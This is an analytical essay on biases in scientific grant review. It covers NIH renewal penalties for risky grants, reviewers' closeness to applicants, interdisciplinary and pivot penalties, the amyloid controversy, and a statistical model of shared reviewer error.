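| Disruption | later papers cite its most disruptive paper but not the work that paper built on | +8.9 | –2.2 | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | its papers pair subject headings that the investigator hadn't paired in the previous five years | +4.1 | –2.8 | 6.9 |
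| Standing out | its papers pair headings that no other funded proposal in the same study section paired that year | +2.7 | –1.3 | 4.0 |

These gaps are large relative to the average renewal rate of 45%. The riskiest tenth did worse than the safest tenth on every measure. The pattern held across NIH's institutes, stayed fairly stable over time, and was no weaker at a grant's second or third renewal than at its first.

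In every row, however, the safest tenth gained more than the riskiest tenth lost. For disruption, about four-fifths of the gap comes from the advantage of the safest grants, and the most disruptive grants did better than those that were only highly disruptive. So NIH panels may reward steady, predictable research programmes more than they punish risky ones. The effect on what NIH funds is similar either way, but a special funding scheme for extremely risky work would do little about a preference for very safe work over moderately risky work.

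More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risky grants were less likely. Azoulay and Greenblatt measured a grant's novelty by the share of heading pairs in its papers that had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. Controlling for novelty barely changed the risk penalty.

This makes sense once we separate what is new to a scientist from what is new to everyone. A kidney specialist who takes up a standard method from liver research is pivoting, but her work may contain nothing new to biology, and her panel may doubt that she can do it well. A colleague who has used the same technique for years and applies it to a newly discovered molecule is doing more novel work with less risk.

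The figures in the table come from the February 2025 version of the working paper. In the abstract of a later revision, Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk as the scientist's choice, made in advance, to work on something whose possible outcomes vary more or are less well understood than those of the alternatives. They still report lower renewal rates for riskier grants on all four measures, but the abstract gives no new figures. Franzoni and Veugelers give the penalty as 4% to 9.5%, which leaves out the 11.1-point gap for disruption.

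### How far to trust the renewal figures

All four measures of risk are based on results. A scientist who chose a safe project and did one paper badly can have the same spread of citations as one who chose a risky project. The panels couldn't have known the long-run citations used to calculate that spread, so they must have been responding to something correlated with it. Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't read the renewal proposals, so they have to assume that a grant that was risky in one cycle would have been risky in the next.

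They also couldn't see who had applied for renewal. A scientist who has changed subjects may let the old grant lapse, which would look like a penalty for pivoting. They argue that most grantees do apply, since 35.9% of the grants in their sample won renewal in 2015 and NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications that year. But those figures show only that there was about one application per grant. The figures would be the same if half the grantees had applied twice, after an initial rejection, and the other half had never applied.

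Grants whose original proposals already described a change of direction are better evidence against this explanation. The investigators did what they had promised, but NIH still renewed these grants less often when their papers departed further from earlier work.

Azoulay and Greenblatt report that risk is correlated with lower renewal rates but don't claim to have shown that it caused them. Unmeasured differences between investigators could explain the pattern. By one standard test, though, those differences would have to matter more than everything the study adjusted for, which is somewhat reassuring because the adjustments were extensive.

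They also call their estimates a lower bound, because NIH had already rejected some risky projects before the study began. But a renewal panel can hold disappointing papers against a grant, while a panel reading a first application has no results from the project to criticise. The penalty could therefore be smaller at the first application, in which case the estimates may not be a lower bound. Azoulay (2023) had proposed that NIH use its confidential records of all applications to check this.

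Even a real novelty penalty might be justified. A funding process is conservative here only if it favours conventional projects more than their expected value warrants. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think that NIH does.

The penalty was larger on most measures for new investigators and for more novel research. The researchers argue that a funder should be especially willing to experiment when it knows little about a person or a field, since it has more to learn. They are right about the value of information, but the larger penalty may have an innocent explanation, because one poor paper should change a reviewer's opinion of a little-known scientist more than of someone with thirty years of good papers. In addition, the larger penalty for novel research was clear only for pivoting and standing out.

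Their other argument is that, among renewed grants, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that patents cited more often, which would follow if NIH had held risky grants to a higher standard. For extreme outcomes, though, the result reversed after adjusting for the grant's earlier productivity. And as with the British interdisciplinary teams, the renewed risky grants could be better on average without any bias if risky grants vary more in quality.

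There is good evidence that riskier NIH grants win renewal less often, but only suggestive evidence that NIH would do better to renew more of them.

### Faults count for more than merits

One possible cause of caution is how reviewers respond to each other's scores. In a field experiment, Lane and colleagues (2022) recruited 369 evaluators for two real grant competitions with 97 projects and showed them other people's scores, varying whether these were higher or lower than the evaluator's own. Evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. According to the blogger Michael Roberto, the researchers' interpretation is that reviewers worry more about funding a bad project than about missing a good one.

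Some of this asymmetry is sensible, because a single fatal flaw can ruin a project whatever its other merits. But if risky proposals have more visible weaknesses, or provoke more disagreement, the asymmetry will hurt them more than safe ones.

In *Peer review*, Gallo and Schmaling tested the effect of weaknesses directly. Each of the 605 reviewers scored a flawless summary of an invented NIH proposal and a version with a risky plan, an inexperienced investigator or both. The descriptions of the project's importance and innovation did not change.

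When the problem was the investigator, 65% of reviewers gave the flawed summary a worse score. The share was 79% when the problem was the plan and 88% when it was both. Reviewers also gave worse scores to things that hadn't changed. For example, they marked down the investigator when only the plan was risky. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risk dominates reviewers' judgements and may reduce the chances of risky research with a large potential impact.

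The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The flawed proposals offered the same benefit as the flawless one but were less likely to achieve it, so they deserved worse scores. To test for excessive caution, the experimenters would have needed a proposal with a lower chance of success and a correspondingly larger benefit.

Gallo and Schmaling did find that scores for the riskier summaries were more scattered. Part of this may come from NIH's scale. Most scores for a flawless proposal bunch near 1 because reviewers can't go lower, while scores for a middling proposal can spread in both directions. They also cite an ICC of 0.15 as a sign of the scatter. Judging by the variances they report, this ICC is the share of unexplained variation that comes from some reviewers being consistently harsher than others, so it isn't comparable to the ICCs for agreement about proposals.

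Johnson and Proudfoot (2024) found that people's judgements of an idea's value varied more when the idea was more novel. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, the scores of novel proposals varied no more than those of other proposals. Bold proposals may therefore divide reviewers more, but a funder cannot assume that they do.

Gallo and Schmaling observe that their summaries described the benefits vaguely but the dangers precisely. For example, reviewers read that the work had high potential to help patients, but that toxicity in the first stage would make the later stages impossible. Real proposals probably have the same imbalance, because a scientist can explain exactly how an experiment might go wrong long before anyone knows how valuable its success would be.

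Funders' scoring rules can make this worse. Franzoni and Veugelers report research in which reviewers' scores for a proposal's methods counted about twice as much towards their overall judgement as their scores for its potential impact. They also describe a problem, raised by Franzoni and Stephan, with scoring impact with a single number. Suppose one project has a small chance of transforming a field and another will almost certainly produce a minor improvement. A reviewer may give both a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, so the funder can't tell from the scores which project the reviewer thought could be a breakthrough.

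NIH's overall impact score has this problem too. A funder could instead ask reviewers to estimate separately the size of the possible benefit and the chance of achieving it. The funder could then decide for itself how much risk to accept, though the reviewers' guesses would be no more accurate.

### Applicants who hold back

A funder can also end up with safe projects because scientists propose nothing else. Suppose a safe project is certain to produce a benefit of 10 and a bold one has a one-in-ten chance of producing 100, so their expected values are equal. A funder that supports 20 independent bold projects has an 88% chance of at least one success. A scientist who commits the next five years to one of them has a 90% chance of failure, and may then have to lay off staff or close the laboratory.

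Scientists can therefore reasonably be more cautious than their funders should be. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, in which 78% said they would change their research programme significantly if funders' demands didn't constrain them. The changes included more ambitious research, new topics and hypotheses that others thought unlikely to succeed. The share is high, even though people may overstate their boldness in a survey and these respondents had all sought money from an unusual funder.

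The caution may also outlast the grant. Franzoni and Veugelers report that Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström (2025) found that doctoral students pick up their supervisors' attitudes to risk and keep them for ten years after training, even when they change institution and topic. Students working on grant-funded projects took fewer risks.

Funders can't easily promise to forgive failure, because a bold project that failed and a badly run one may both end without a publication. A funder that protects scientists from bad luck will also protect some who did poor work. Longer grants help a little, since they give an unsuccessful project time to produce something else.

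Applicants adapt before they submit, so comparing accepted proposals with rejected ones can miss much of the caution in a funding system. A panel may treat every proposal fairly and still fund a conservative set of projects. But applicants also seem to respond to invitations, as the high share of novel scientists among SINERGIA's applicants suggests.

### Does averaging punish divisive proposals?

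Averaging reviewers' scores often favours proposals that divide reviewers, although critics often blame it for doing the opposite. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes the critics' usual argument, which is that radical ideas lose because they divide reviewers, while averages favour proposals with consistently high marks.

Take a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 best, and a funder that pays for proposals with a panel average of at least 7. If panel averages for a given proposal follow a bell curve around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $s$, the chance of funding is

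$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{7 - m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose a proposal would average 5 over all possible panels. If $s$ is 1, it has to land two standard deviations above its mean, which happens about 2% of the time. If reviewers disagree more and $s$ rises to 1.5, the bar is only 1.33 standard deviations away and the chance rises to about 9%. Disagreement has made this proposal four times as likely to win.

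Reviewer disagreement lowers the chance of funding only for proposals whose mean score is above the funding threshold. For a proposal with a mean of 8, the same increase in disagreement lowers that chance from 84% to 75%. Most funders reject most proposals, so the typical proposal falls below the threshold and is more likely to be funded when reviewers disagree.

Averaging works against divisive proposals below the bar only if they differ in some other way, such as having a lower mean score or lopsided scatter. In the example, the mean would have to fall from 5 to 4 to cancel the benefit of the extra scatter. To see the effect of lopsided scatter, suppose each of four reviewers has an 80% chance of giving a 6 and a 20% chance of giving a 1. The mean is 5, but the panel average can't exceed 6, so the proposal never wins. If each reviewer instead has an 80% chance of giving a 4 and a 20% chance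 of giving a 9, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the proposal wins about 3% of the time.

Discussion could lower the mean through the asymmetry that Lane and colleagues found. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal an 8 and a 4, which average 6. After they compare scores, the enthusiast comes down by 1.5 points and the critic goes up by only 0.5, so the average falls to 5.5. Two reviewers who both started at 6 would have had no reason to move. The disagreement harms the proposal here only because the reviewers discussed it, and averaging their original scores would have prevented the harm. This fits the Danish evidence, where a penalty for novelty appeared only after panels had met.

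Direct evidence on such rules is scarce. Boudreau (2026) notes in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* that experiments have largely not explored how funders should combine individual evaluations into decisions.

### Funders that treat disagreement differently

Averaging may still discard useful information, even if it doesn't systematically disadvantage projects that reviewers disagree about. Carson and colleagues asked active biomedical researchers who had won NIH funding to rank projects, four at a time. Each project had a real, anonymised abstract and 30 invented review scores, shown with their average and spread. The experimenters assigned the scores at random, so they could separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the project itself.

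The researchers preferred projects that divided reviewers. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse for each increase of 1 in the variance of the scores. Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the variance from 1 to 4, so they would accept an average about 0.3 points worse on NIH's nine-point scale. The preference was stronger among those whose own research was closer to the project.

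When Carson and colleagues applied the preferences of these closer experts to several sets of review scores, about 10% of funding decisions changed on average. Applying the full sample's preferences changed 5%. In a separate experiment, participants whose budget shrank cut the more divisive projects first, but those whose budget grew didn't add many such projects. Divisive projects may therefore be among the first to lose support when money is tight.

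This shows what scientists say they would fund, but not which funding choices work. The participants had nothing at stake, and they may have weighed the spread of scores partly because the experimenters displayed it prominently. Wang's analysis of rejected conference papers did track outcomes, and it found no advantage for papers with a lone supporter. The Unjournal, which publicly evaluates research, has released evaluations of the Carson paper and a brief author response in Hutchins, Dumlao and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*.

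Some real funders seem to favour disputed proposals. Goldstein and Kearney (2017), whom Carson and colleagues cite, studied ARPA-E, the US energy department's counterpart to DARPA. Its programme directors can overrule reviewers' scores, and they tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed about. So one person with discretion can make bolder choices than ranking by average score would produce, although disputed proposals aren't necessarily good choices.

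The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, is the best-known contrast with NIH. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists it supported with NIH grantees. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the Howard Hughes scientists produced more novel work and more variable results, with more hits and more flops. We would expect this from a funder that encourages risk.

But the institute differs from NIH in several ways at once. It gives longer grants, doesn't require preliminary results and doesn't expect early findings. It also selects its scientists differently, and it may pick people who would have taken more risks anyway. The comparison shows that a funder can support a riskier mix of research than NIH's, but not which of these practices another funder should copy.

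NIH's own programmes for high-risk research are small. In 2021 it made 106 such awards, worth $329 million over five years, or 1.8% of what it spent on R01-type awards that year, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt. Stephan and Franzoni put the success rate for one of these programmes, the Pioneer Award, at about 5%, and report concern that such odds discourage people from applying.

Giving officers money and freedom doesn't guarantee that they will use them either. From 1990 to 2006, NSF ran a programme for high-risk research called SGER, whose programme directors made every decision without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers report that an evaluation found it highly successful at producing transformative science. Yet the directors routinely spent only a small part of the money available to them.

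## Closeness: how reviewers judge work near to and far from their own

A reviewer can be close to a proposal in subject, in school of thought or through personal ties. Two kidney specialists who study the same protein are close in subject even if they disagree about it. People in the same school of thought agree on which questions matter and which methods to trust, even if they study different organs. Personal ties include those between co-authors, between colleagues, and between supervisors and their former students. In alignment, an interpretability researcher and someone who tests debate between AI systems work on different subjects, but both may think that experiments on today's models are the best way forward.

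These kinds of closeness overlap, because people tend to write papers with others who share their methods. A study that measures one kind usually partly measures the others too. Conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover personal ties. NIH bars an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it, but it has no such rule for a panel member who works on the same problem or belongs to the same school of thought.

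### Favouritism and knowledge on NIH panels

A reviewer who works on the same problem as an applicant may want that problem to get more money, but is also more likely to know whether the project is good. Li found both effects at NIH in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). She explains how she separated them in a longer draft of the study, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which covers 93,558 R01 applications that 250 study sections reviewed between 1992 and 2005.

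Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists are cited more, so an applicant with many related reviewers may be a better scientist. To get around this, she used the difference between permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in as needed. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. But permanent members have more influence, because they usually write the initial critiques for eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members write them for only one or two.

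Li compared the funding rates of applicants who came before the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of its members, but differed in how many of those members were permanent. For example, two permanent members might have cited one applicant, and two temporary members the other. The citations suggest that the two applicants are about equally well regarded, but the members whose work is close to the first applicant's have more influence.

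Li also needed to know how good each application was, including the rejected ones. R01 applicants usually have to show substantial preliminary results, so they often publish part of the proposed work whether or not they win. Li matched the words in each application's title with papers that the applicant published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. She measured quality by later citations to those papers. NIH's institutes had different funding lines, so some applications were funded while others with the same score were not. As a check, she compared these two groups and found no systematic difference in measured quality.

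Leaving out the control variables, her model of the funding decision $D$ is

$$D = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 Q + \alpha_2 R + \alpha_3 RQ$$

where $Q$ is the application's quality and $R$ is its relatedness to permanent members. If $\alpha_2$ is positive, related applications have an advantage whatever their quality, and Li calls this bias. If $\alpha_3$ is positive, quality makes more difference to the decision when influential reviewers know the area, and she calls this expertise.

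In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1% of the average chance. The draft attributes about 0.5 of the 0.7 points to bias, as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter-standard-deviation increase in quality. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) gives the published article's figure as 2.2% rather than 3.1%.

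The estimate for expertise is larger in relative terms. Every hundred later citations was associated with a 0.67-percentage-point higher chance of funding for applicants with no related permanent member, and a 1.09-point higher chance for applicants with one. By these estimates, one related permanent member raised the chance of funding by about half a point for an application whose papers were never cited afterward, and by about 1.8 points for one whose papers later received 300 citations.

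Li then estimated what would have happened if panels had treated related applicants like everyone else, with neither the favouritism nor the extra knowledge. About 2,500 funding decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a loss of around 3% for the published version. In the published abstract, Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. A funder that removed close reviewers would therefore probably lose a little quality.

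Some of this apparent expertise may be shared taste, because her measure of quality relies on later citations, and the specialists who cite a paper may have the same preferences as close reviewers. Comparing applicants cited by the same number of reviewers removes the simplest version of this problem, but not a preference shared by a whole specialty.

The 2–3% is also small compared with the differences between study sections. In Li's draft, one standard deviation more quality raised an application's chance of funding by 6.3% at the median panel and 13.3% at the 75th percentile. Without the influence of related reviewers, the median would have fallen to 4.7%. In the worst quarter to third of panels, better applications were less likely to win. Some of those panels may have been favouring new investigators or pursuing other aims that citations don't measure. Even so, NIH could have gained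 more by finding out what was wrong with its worst panels than by changing the rules about who is too close to review.

### Why close reviewers were harsher at Harvard

In the Harvard experiment, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, which seems to contradict Li, though the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Harvard experiment | Li's study of NIH |
|---|---|---|
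| Sign of closeness | Reviewer's papers and the proposal share subject headings | Reviewer has cited the applicant |
| Applicant's name | Hidden | Visible |
| How reviewers worked | Alone | In a panel that discussed applications |
| What an applicant could win at this stage | $2,500 for an idea | A grant averaging $1.7 million |
| Outcome | Each reviewer's score | The panel's decision |

Differences in how closeness was measured probably explain part of the conflict. People who share subject headings work on the same topic but may be rivals. A citation more often means that the reviewer found the work useful, although scientists also cite papers to criticise them. Li's related reviewers are therefore likely to include more people from the applicant's own school of thought, and they could recognise applicants by name.

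The reviewers also had different things to gain. A study section member can bring a large grant, and the attention that follows, to their own specialty. Li quotes a neurotoxicologist on a panel who admitted to thinking that applicants outside the field weren't "doing interesting science". A reviewer at Harvard evaluating a short anonymous proposal could do much less for their specialty. Boudreau and colleagues attribute specialists' harsher scores to their noticing more faults.

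That could be true at NIH too without affecting Li's result much. NIH's staff choose the assigned reviewers for their knowledge of the topic, so nearly every application gets a reader who can find its faults. The Harvard experiment included reviewers with no connection to the disease, and much of the difference in scores may be between them and the specialists.

Close reviewers can be harsher on average and still help applicants win. A reviewer who knows little about a topic should keep every estimate near the average, while one who knows a lot can confidently call a proposal excellent or hopeless. Suppose that on a scale where 10 is best, proposals average 5 and the funder pays for those that its reviewers put at 6 or more. If distant reviewers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.75, about 9% of proposals are funded. If close reviewers' estimates have a standard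 deviation of 1.05, about 17% are. If the close reviewers also score every proposal 0.3 points lower, about 11% are funded, which is still more than with the distant reviewers.

This can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, close reviewers would hurt weak proposals, and in Li's estimates even applications without later citations gained slightly. Some favouritism seems to remain. The best way to measure it would be to repeat the Harvard experiment, show the applicants' names to a random half of the reviewers, and record both shared subject headings and whether reviewers had cited the applicant. If closeness in subject lowers scores while a history of citing the applicant raises them, the two studies agree.

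Both studies suggest that specialists know something useful. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the closest experts' ranking was more meaningful than the average of many reviewers with less expertise, especially among the best proposals. Li's evidence is stronger because Boudreau and colleagues had no project results to check this against.

### Co-authors and schools of thought

Most research on personal ties has found that reviewers favour people they are connected to. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe two studies of a Swedish fellowship competition in medicine. In the first, by Wennerås and Wold in 1997, applicants from a reviewer's own institution scored 0.22 points higher on a 0-to-4 scale. In the second, ten years later, such applicants scored 15% higher. Reviewers for South Korea's national research foundation slightly favoured current and former colleagues, and Italian promotion committees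 favoured their members' co-authors.

It is hard to say how much of this is unfair, because grant reviewers have to predict what an applicant will do, and a colleague who works nearby may know that the applicant is careful or that the new method already works. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore looked at finished work, where every reviewer has the same manuscript and private knowledge should matter much less.

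One study examined 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the research is valid, not how new or important it is. The study measured how many steps separated each reviewer from the manuscript's authors in the co-authorship network, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. Reviewers' recommendations, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), were about 0.11 points more favourable for each step closer.

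Reviewers were more favourable to their co-authors, and to their co-authors' co-authors, than to scientists three or more steps away in the co-authorship network. Favouritism would explain the preference for co-authors, since people can gain from helping their collaborators. But a scientist has little reason to do favours for a co-author's co-author, whom they may never have met. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that the network mostly tracks schools of thought, and that reviewers find work more convincing when its authors share their assumptions.

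That is a reasonable reading, though they only inferred the schools from the network. People two steps apart may still meet at conferences and want to stay on good terms. They may also be closer in subject and understand the methods better, in which case the distant reviewers would be mistaken. The study has no independent measure of quality, so it shows that at least one group's judgements are off, but not whether close reviewers are too generous or distant ones too strict.

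The Harvard result makes subject knowledge a less likely explanation, since reviewers closer to the subject tended to give lower scores. Journal editors also usually pick reviewers who know a manuscript's topic, so the remaining differences between reviewers are more likely to concern how they think the topic should be studied.

Two reviewers of the same manuscript agreed poorly even when they judged only its validity, with a reliability of 0.19. Scientists therefore disagree about what counts as sound work as well as about vague criteria such as importance. A funder that gave its reviewers more precise instructions would still have disagreements about soundness.

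If reviewers favour work close to their own because they are helping friends, the funder should stop them from reviewing those friends' proposals. If they favour it because they judge by the standards of their own school of thought, excluding co-authors still leaves other members of that school as reviewers. The funder then needs to recruit reviewers from other schools, which a mix of ages and genders wouldn't guarantee.

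Grant panels also seem to judge applicants by their type of research. *Similar-to-me effects in the grant application process* (2023) compared panels oriented towards basic research with those oriented towards applied research. Applicants with a more applied record were less likely to win funding from a basic panel, but their record made no difference with an applied panel. A general preference for similar people wouldn't explain this, because the applied panels didn't favour applied researchers. Members of the basic panels may have looked down on applied work, or thought that a basic-research grant shouldn't pay for it.

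### Proposals from outside the field

A proposal that combines two fields is partly unfamiliar to nearly everyone who reviews it. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which covers everything from physics to the humanities. Applicants list their project's fields and the share of each. Bromham and colleagues measured how interdisciplinary each proposal was by adapting a measure of species diversity from ecology. A proposal scores higher if its fields have more equal shares and are further apart in the official classification. For example, a project that is half history and half chemistry would score high, while one that is nine-tenths organic chemistry and one-tenth inorganic chemistry would score low.

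Proposals that were more interdisciplinary were less likely to win funding in each of the five years, and the difference remained after adjusting for the number of collaborators, the main field and the type of institution. The data include every rejected proposal, whereas much research on grants is weakened by the lack of such data.

But it doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. Bromham and colleagues couldn't measure the quality of the proposals, and a project that needs two kinds of expertise may be harder to plan well. Each reviewer may also have found real faults in the half they knew, as a chemist would if the chemistry in a history project were out of date.

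*Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) matched researchers whose grants crossed disciplines with similar specialists, using 44,419 grants that the UK's research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. The interdisciplinary researchers' papers had less impact in the short run, but these researchers won more grants and more money in the long run.

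This qualifies the Australian result but doesn't contradict it, because a single interdisciplinary proposal can be at a disadvantage even if the people who write such proposals do well over a career, perhaps because they can apply to more programmes. Sun and colleagues also had data only on awarded grants, which excludes researchers who tried to cross disciplines and never won one. The researchers in the data may therefore be unusually able or persistent.

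An applicant can also be an outsider by moving from one field to another, even if the proposal isn't interdisciplinary. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured such moves in millions of papers and patents. For papers, they compared the journals cited in a researcher's new paper with those the researcher had cited before. The less the two sets of journals overlap, the farther the researcher has moved by this measure.

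Papers and patents had less impact the further researchers moved from their previous work. This held in nearly every field and at all career stages, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades. Work that involved a large move was also less likely to be published.

Researchers who change direction may differ from those who don't, since some move because their old research was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at moves prompted by outside events. The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers from many fields into work on the virus, and retractions pushed others away from topics they had been building on. The penalty appeared in these cases too, so weak researchers looking for something new don't fully explain it.

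If newcomers' projects have less impact on average, a grant reviewer who expects less from a newcomer is forecasting accurately. Such forecasts could explain part of the lower renewal rate that Azoulay and Greenblatt found for NIH grantees who pivoted. But Hill's result doesn't justify an unlimited penalty. Suppose an insider's project will earn 40 citations on average and a newcomer's 30. A reviewer who marks the newcomer down as though the figure were 10 is right to expect less, but is still biased.

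An average can also mislead when the proposal contains better information. If an experienced statistician moves into kidney research with a kidney specialist as a partner and a finished pilot study, most of the reasons for expecting less from newcomers don't apply. A reviewer who deducts the usual amount anyway may reject a good project. Li's findings suggest that specialists are better able than generalists to recognize such exceptions, if they are willing to.

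Citations are again a doubtful standard, because a newcomer has fewer friends and former students in the new field, and people there may not read work by someone they don't know. Some of the pivot penalty could therefore come from the same coolness towards outsiders that grant reviewers show, in which case it can't justify the reviewers' coolness. This probably isn't the full explanation, because patents also have lower impact after a pivot, and their impact depends less on the opinions of a scientific community.

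Outsiders who expect to lose may also not apply at all. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, reports Li's example of a researcher who knows that NIH is biased against her field and asks why she should put effort into an application. The American Economic Association's summary similarly warns that students from minorities or rural institutions may decide not to enter a field that looks clubby.

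### When a leading scientist dies

To test whether an established group keeps outsiders away, researchers need an event that weakens the group for reasons unrelated to its ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses the early deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. It identifies the small subfields each had worked in, using PubMed's software for suggesting related papers, and compares them with similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

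After a scientist's death, their former co-authors published about a fifth fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published a little over 8% more. Many of these people were new to the subfield. Their papers drew on different earlier literature than the established group's papers did, and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

Outsiders had apparently been able to do valuable work in these subfields all along but had stayed out. Azoulay and colleagues think that they mostly chose not to challenge a famous person in that person's own subfield. Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on NIH panels when they died, so they can't have kept many outsiders away by rejecting their papers and grant applications.

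After a star scientist was gone, fewer outsiders entered the subfield if the remaining scientists had often written papers together, or if the subfield's papers mostly cited each other and shared an approach. Fewer also entered if the star's former collaborators held positions on NIH panels or at journals. A tightly knit group can thus keep control of a subfield after losing its leader, and it may not need to reject anyone if outsiders expect a poor reception.

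The study concerns publications, so it provides only indirect evidence about grant review. It shows that the balance between insiders and outsiders changed and that the newcomers' work was good, but it doesn't show that the stars had been bad for science. A leading scientist may have built the subfield, and the fall in the collaborators' output is a loss.

That last finding can be reconciled with Hill's evidence that people who change direction do worse. These subfields are very small, so an outsider could enter one by moving only a short distance, and Hill's penalty is largest for long moves. Hill and colleagues also averaged over everyone who moved, including those who shouldn't have, while Azoulay and colleagues looked at who came in when an obstacle disappeared. These people likely already had a promising idea and were waiting for a chance to pursue it. A funder that wants such people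 has to make entry easier for those with good ideas, which is harder than encouraging everyone to change fields.

### The dispute over amyloid

Alzheimer's research is the best-known case of scientists accusing a dominant school of holding back its rivals. The brains of people with the disease contain clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. According to the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992, the build-up of this fragment starts the disease and the other damage follows. Other researchers have put more weight on inflammation, infections, the cell's energy supply or the protein tau.

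The journalist Sharon Begley made the case against the amyloid school in a 2019 article for the medical news site STAT, *The maddening saga of how an Alzheimer's 'cabal' thwarted progress toward a cure for decades*. More than two dozen scientists with other ideas told her that believers in amyloid had influenced which papers the leading journals published, which projects won grants and who got tenure. One drug after another had removed amyloid or blocked its production without helping patients. If the critics are right, years of research on alternatives never happened because the reviewers all belonged to one school.

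Begley also wrote that the amyloid researchers believed the hypothesis and thought concentrating on it was the fastest way to a treatment, and that they were neither organised nor ill-intentioned. This fits the pattern at *PLOS ONE*, where reviewers' favour extended to people they had no close connection with. Conflict-of-interest rules would have done little about it, since a reviewer doesn't need to know an applicant to think the applicant is working on the wrong thing.

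The amyloid school can point to strong genetic evidence in its defence. Families with certain inherited mutations develop Alzheimer's unusually early, and the affected genes either code for the protein from which amyloid-beta is cut or help to cut that protein. A rare mutation that reduces amyloid-beta production protects against the disease. No rival idea had genetic evidence of that quality, so an unbiased panel with limited money could reasonably have preferred amyloid projects.

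Two drugs have since strengthened the defence. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 1,795 participants in which lecanemab, an antibody against amyloid, slowed patients' decline by 27% over eighteen months. The US Food and Drug Administration gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved a similar drug, donanemab, in 2024. Critics answer that 27% came to 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, which a patient's family might not notice, and that the drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Defenders can also point out that researchers now test many other approaches. A 2025 review by Cummings and colleagues found that fewer than a quarter of the Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials targeted amyloid.

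Neither the failed trials nor the successful ones can settle whether reviewers treated rival ideas unfairly. Amyloid could be an important cause of the disease and still have received too large a share of the money, because researchers usually learn more from the first few hundred projects on an idea than from the next few hundred. Reviewers could also have been right to reject most proposals on rival ideas even if amyloid had turned out to be harmless. The present variety of drug trials is weak evidence of how panels behaved in the 1990s, when the complaints begin.

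The testimony Begley collected is worth taking seriously because so many people described similar experiences. But NIH rejects most applications, and a scientist whose application was rejected for being weak can sincerely believe it was rejected for being unorthodox. The best evidence would be reviewers' scores for amyloid and rival proposals of similar quality, along with each reviewer's school of thought. NIH destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting, at least in the years Li studied, but it kept the panels' final scores and attendance lists. Someone could therefore still test whether rival proposals did worse before panels with more amyloid researchers.

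## Shared error: what a small pool of reviewers adds and takes away

Reviewers can disagree widely and still share an error, as long as the shared error is small compared with their individual errors. So although reviewers of a single NIH application often give it very different scores, reviewers could still have turned down rival ideas for the same bad reason year after year, as critics of the amyloid school say they did.

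### Merit, shared error and individual error

The earlier formula for a score had a term for the bias of reviewers in general. Here that term belongs to a particular pool $k$, and another pool may have a different one:

$$s_{ij} = q_j + b_{kj} + e_{ij}$$

The score is the proposal's merit $q$, plus the error that members of the pool share about that proposal, plus the reviewer's individual error. If the three are uncorrelated, their variances add up, and the ICC for reviewers from one pool is

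$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_q + V_b}{V_q + V_b + V_e}$$

Merit and shared error both count as agreement, so the ICC can't tell them apart.

Suppose the variances are 0.15 for merit, 0.10 for shared error and 0.75 for individual error. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any funder. The ICC is then 0.25, about what the Norwegian and Austrian funders have. Averaging $n$ reviewers from one pool divides only the individual error by $n$, so with three reviewers merit accounts for $0.15/(0.15 + 0.10 + 0.25)$, or 0.30, of the variance in average scores. With one reviewer from each of three pools whose errors are independent, the shared error is also divided by three, and merit's share rises to 0.35.

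| Reviewers | All from one pool | Split evenly among three independent pools |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.82 |

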